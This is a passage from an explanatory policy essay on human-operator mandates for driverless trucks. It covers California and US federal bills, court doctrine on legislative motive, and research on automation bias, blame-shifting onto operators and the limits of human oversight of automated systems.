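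Airbags could save insurers money only by preventing injuries, whereas a union has an interest in keeping an operator's job regardless of how many errors the operator catches, although operators also have their own safety at stake. In that respect, the truck bills look more like the scrubber rule Yandle described, which helped producers of dirty coal regardless of how clean the air became. Developers gain from removing the operator, but they can lose their permits after a serious crash, as Cruise did.

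A flawed bill may still be better than none. In the earlier example, if a truck is equally likely to be poor or good, an operator prevents an average of 1.6 crashes per million miles. If the bill needed union support to pass, a legislator worried about safety could reasonably have accepted provisions on jobs. That argument is weaker where a regulator can already require an operator, as the DMV could. It also doesn't justify leaving out the duty to watch the road, since including it would not have eliminated any jobs.

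### How American courts treat motive

If a company challenged an operator mandate under the US Constitution, judges would probably give little weight to why legislators had passed it. Under rational basis review, courts uphold most economic laws if they can think of a legitimate purpose that the law might rationally serve. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the Supreme Court called the legislature's actual motive "entirely irrelevant" under this standard and let legislators rely on "rational speculation" without evidence.

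Minnesota banned non-returnable plastic milk containers but allowed paper cartons, supposedly to help the environment. A state trial court found that the real aim was to help some local dairies and the pulpwood industry. In *Minnesota v. Clover Leaf Creamery* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld the ban anyway, because legislators could rationally have believed that it would reduce waste.

Courts disagree about whether to uphold laws whose only plausible purpose is to protect a trade from competition. The best-known cases concern coffins, which Tennessee, Oklahoma and Louisiana allowed only licensed funeral businesses to sell. In *Craigmiles v. Giles* (2002), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit struck down Tennessee's law, which required people who only wanted to sell coffins to train for two years as funeral directors. The court held that protecting one group from competition was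 not a legitimate purpose.

Two years later, in *Powers v. Harris*, the Tenth Circuit upheld Oklahoma's similar law and held that a state may favour a local industry for its own sake. In *St. Joseph Abbey v. Castille* (2013), Benedictine monks who made wooden coffins challenged the Louisiana law, and the Fifth Circuit sided with them. The court accepted that a law may benefit an industry while serving the public, but it did not accept that benefiting the industry is enough alone to justify a law.

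All three courts would probably uphold an operator mandate, because a licensed trucker can brake when the truck fails to, whereas embalming skills don't make anyone better at selling coffins. They might even uphold the mandate written only to protect jobs, since keeping people employed is a broader aim than protecting sellers from rivals, though that mandate would be safest in the Tenth Circuit.

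AB 33's uneven coverage would have been its weakest point in the Ninth Circuit, which includes California. In *Merrifield v. Lockyer* (2008), that court rejected part of a California licensing rule for pest control. The rule required a licence for people who kept out mice, rats or pigeons without using pesticides, but not for people who did the same with bats or raccoons, although the second group was more likely to encounter pesticides.

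A later case suggests that AB 33 would have survived a court challenge. In *Olson v. California* (2024), Uber and Postmates challenged a law that made it harder to treat workers as self-employed. They argued that it exempted comparable businesses, such as a dog-walking app, because its author, Lorena Gonzalez, was hostile to them. Gonzalez later led the California Labor Federation. An eleven-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit rejected the challenge because legislators could have had a sensible reason to treat ride and delivery companies differently.

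Motive matters more under a 1994 federal trucking law, which bars states from enforcing laws related to a trucking company's prices, routes or services but lets them regulate motor vehicle safety. In *City of Columbus v. Ours Garage* (2002), the Supreme Court limited this exception to rules "genuinely responsive to safety concerns". A company could argue that an operator mandate affects its prices and services. It might lose, since the Ninth Circuit has let California apply some ordinary labour laws, such as meal-break rules, to trucking. But if a court accepted the argument, a mandate openly meant to protect jobs could not use the safety exception. Anyone drafting a job-protection bill therefore has a legal reason to present it as a safety bill.

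Courts can strike down a rule even when the state calls it a safety measure. *Kassel v. Consolidated Freightways* (1981) concerned Iowa's ban on most 65-foot double trailers, which neighbouring states allowed. The evidence showed that these trucks were about as safe as the ones Iowa permitted, and the Supreme Court struck down the ban as too great a burden on interstate commerce. Two justices concluded that Iowa's real aim was to push traffic onto other states' roads. California's bills would be easier to defend because they treated local and out-of-state trucks alike, though a driverless truck from Arizona would still have had to pick up an operator at the border.

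### The federal bills

The *AMERICA DRIVES Act* (2025), a U.S. House bill from Representative Vince Fong of California, would allow Level 4 trucks to operate between states without a human driver, either on board or remote. Its stated purpose is to override state laws "requiring a human occupant".

The BUILD America 250 Act, the transport bill to which a House committee added the two-person rule for trains, would not by itself cancel any state's operator mandate, according to Sidley. Federal law already lets the Department of Transportation override a state truck-safety rule that is stricter than federal rules if the state rule has no safety benefit, is incompatible with federal regulation, or unreasonably burdens interstate commerce. The bill would make sure this power covers automated trucks, according to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *ANS BUILD America 250 Section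 by Section*.

Ariel Wolf, the industry association's general counsel, told Trucking Dive that the bill sets a high safety standard that can override conflicting state laws. That is possible, but the department would first have to hold a proceeding on the state's rule, which it has rarely done. The most prominent case was in 2018, when it overrode California's meal and rest break rules for truckers. The Ninth Circuit upheld that decision under a doctrine that required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court has since abandoned the doctrine, so a similar decision would now be harder to defend.

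In such a proceeding, an operator's effect would matter more than the legislature's motive. To show that a mandate had "no safety benefit", opponents would have to show that operators catch almost no errors and do nothing useful at the roadside. The evidence from experiments and test fleets does not support that claim. Opponents could more easily argue that the mandate is an unreasonable burden, because it costs roughly a dollar a mile.

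The bill would require a person on board vehicles that carry hazardous materials or mainly transport children. According to Peters, Fischer and Little (2026), in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, time that a remote or fallback driver spent monitoring an automated truck would count as driving time, so it could not count as rest. (Despite the title, only the House transport committee had passed the bill, by 62-2 on 22 May.) A separate grant programme would train drivers, mechanics and other workers, which is a way to help workers without keeping a person in every cab.

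The exceptions for children and hazardous cargo are hard to justify on driving safety alone. A manufacturer would already have to show that its vehicle was at least as safe as a human-driven one, and Sidley asks whether keeping the technology out of school buses might make them less safe. An adult on a school bus can also look after the children, and someone beside a leaking tanker can keep people away, but these tasks would justify requiring an attendant, not necessarily a driver.

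Representative Jesús García wanted to add public transport and long-distance coaches. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment Offered by Mr. García of Illinois* (2026) would require an operator on those buses for ten years, or up to 15 if the president extended the period. After that, a federal bus-testing facility could lift the requirement by finding that operators were not necessary for nine tasks. One is controlling the bus if the automation fails, which engineers can test. Another is collecting fares, which has little to do with safety. The last is making ethical judgments "based on intuition, philosophy, and moral values". It is hard to imagine a bus passing a test of that, so the requirement might never end.

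The other main federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), doesn't mention operator mandates. It would stop states from prohibiting "in whole or in part" the manufacture or sale of an automated vehicle whose maker had written a safety case, but states would keep their traffic and registration laws. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes similar wording from an earlier draft. Sidley's Adam Raviv thought that draft might still allow state rules for vehicles already in use, Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported. An operator mandate is arguably such a rule, but a developer could answer that it can't sell a truck nobody can run profitably.

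The bill could do more to change what regulators know. Manufacturers would have to report their automated mileage every quarter for five years, which would let the federal government calculate crash rates, something it cannot do from its current reports. But states could no longer require manufacturers to report the more serious crashes to them and would have to use the federal records.

Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. BillTrack50's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) lists a 12-11 subcommittee vote on 10 February as the last action on that bill. Debbie Dingell, the Democrat who helped write it, withdrew her sponsorship and voted no. Davis's *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* (2026) reports that the full House had not voted on BUILD America 250 by early November and was unlikely to before the new Congress. Congress had instead extended existing transport programmes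 until 11 December, according to APTA's *Congress Passes CR and Surface Transportation Authorization Extension* (2026). Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends in January, but Rick Larsen, the Democrat in line to lead the House transport committee, wants to use BUILD America 250 as the starting point for a new bill in 2027.

### What a required human is for

Laws that require a person to supervise a machine have the same difficulties in other fields. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government software and concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. The policies can also make faulty software seem acceptable, because somebody is supposedly checking it.

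The danger with trucks is that a regulator, reassured by the operator in the cab, might approve a system that should still be confined to a test track. In the earlier example, the worse truck crashes six times as often with an operator as the better truck does without one.

Green would make an agency justify both the software and the proposed oversight with evidence, and win public approval, before using either. Requiring proof only for truck operators would be a mistake, because unproven trucks could then run with empty cabs until legislators had shown that operators work. The proper equivalent would be to keep a truck off the road until its developer had shown that it was safe, with or without an operator.

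The law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price see vague purposes as part of the problem. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), they describe nine roles that a person might have in an automated system, including correcting errors, taking over in an emergency, accepting responsibility and dealing with the people the system affects. Another is preserving a human job, which they call the "warm body" role.

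Someone who corrects driving errors has to watch the road constantly, while someone who deals with breakdowns could sleep until the truck stopped. The California bills expected one person to do both jobs. Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue that lawmakers should decide what job the person is there to do and then make sure they can do it.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes effective human oversight partly the developer's job. Developers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them, including by understanding their limits, overriding their output and stopping them. The article does not apply directly to trucks, because the Act leaves vehicles to separate approval rules, but the European Commission must take it into account when writing those rules. A similar duty for truck developers might mean a windscreen display showing whether the truck has detected a stopped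 car ahead. This could help operators who, like many drivers in the Swedish track test, see an obstacle but wait for the vehicle to react.

Developers must also help overseers stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on the system. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, doubt that this is enough, because over-reliance also comes from a system's design and where it is used. A warning was not enough for many of the Swedish drivers either.

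Human oversight also failed to prevent discrimination in an experiment published in 2025 by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. About 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from software, and they were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one. A stopped car is much easier to recognise than a biased recommendation, but a truck operator would have only seconds to respond.

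Human oversight can work when the person is better at the task than the machine. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone analysed 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. The combination tended to help when the person was better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. Few of these tasks resembled driving, but the pattern fits the earlier formula, in which an operator helps a truck that drives poorly and can make one that drives well worse.

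### When operators take the blame

A required operator may also be blamed for failures that were mostly someone else's fault. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for an accident, which protects the system and its makers. She compares this to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a misleading indicator light led operators to think that a valve had closed.

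The Tempe crash partly fits this description. A court convicted the safety driver, and prosecutors never charged Uber, despite the company's failures. But the driver had been streaming a show, so she was not just a scapegoat.

Ordinary people seem to shift blame in the same direction. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad and colleagues (2020) asked participants about crashes in cars where a person and a machine shared control. When both made errors, participants blamed the machine less.

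BUILD America 250 would make the manufacturer of a Level 4 truck responsible for most of a human driver's duties while the truck was moving. Sidley takes this to mean that the law would treat the manufacturer as the driver in a lawsuit. But the bill would preserve existing legal defences. If a state required an operator to watch the road, the manufacturer could argue that the operator should have prevented a crash.

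A mandate written only for safety would make it even easier to blame the operator, because it would create a clear duty to watch. Legislators could protect operators who were watching but had too little time to respond. Liang and colleagues' review suggests setting that limit at about nine seconds. The truck's data and a camera in the cab could show how long the operator had and where they were looking. Operators who had been watching a show would still be held accountable, while the developer would remain responsible for errors that almost nobody could have caught. Unions have as much reason to want this protection as safety campaigners do.

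### Do suspected motives reduce trust?

People are often less persuaded by someone who stands to gain. In *On increasing the persuasiveness of a low prestige communicator* (1966), Walster, Aronson and Abrahams found that a convicted criminal was more persuasive when arguing for prosecutors to have more power than when arguing for them to have less. PACCAR's request for an observer may be convincing for the same reason, since a truck maker gains little by suggesting that its own vehicle isn't ready to run without anyone aboard.

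Admitting an interest can also help. In *Sustainability or Profitability?*, De Vries, Terwel and colleagues (2015) found that participants were more likely to suspect an energy company of greenwashing when it gave an environmental reason for investing in environmental measures than when it gave an economic one. Talking openly about jobs may likewise have made the Teamsters seem more honest, but that doesn't mean people believed what they said about crashes.

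These experiments involved neither unions nor trucks, so they are only indirect evidence about the California dispute. Researchers could test the question directly by showing survey respondents the same operator bill, varying whether the sponsor's reason is safety, jobs or both, and asking whether an operator would prevent crashes. With about 400 people per version, they could expect to detect a fall from 60% to 50% in the share who thought so. They could repeat the survey with safety engineers to see whether experts react the same way.

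Another version of the survey could describe a union that accepts cameras to monitor operators' attention, published figures on how often operators catch the truck's errors, and a fixed error rate at which the operator is no longer required. A union that wanted only to protect jobs would have good reason to refuse those terms, so accepting them should make its safety argument more believable. Developers could make a similar offer by publishing every takeover and letting outsiders check what the truck would have done without it.
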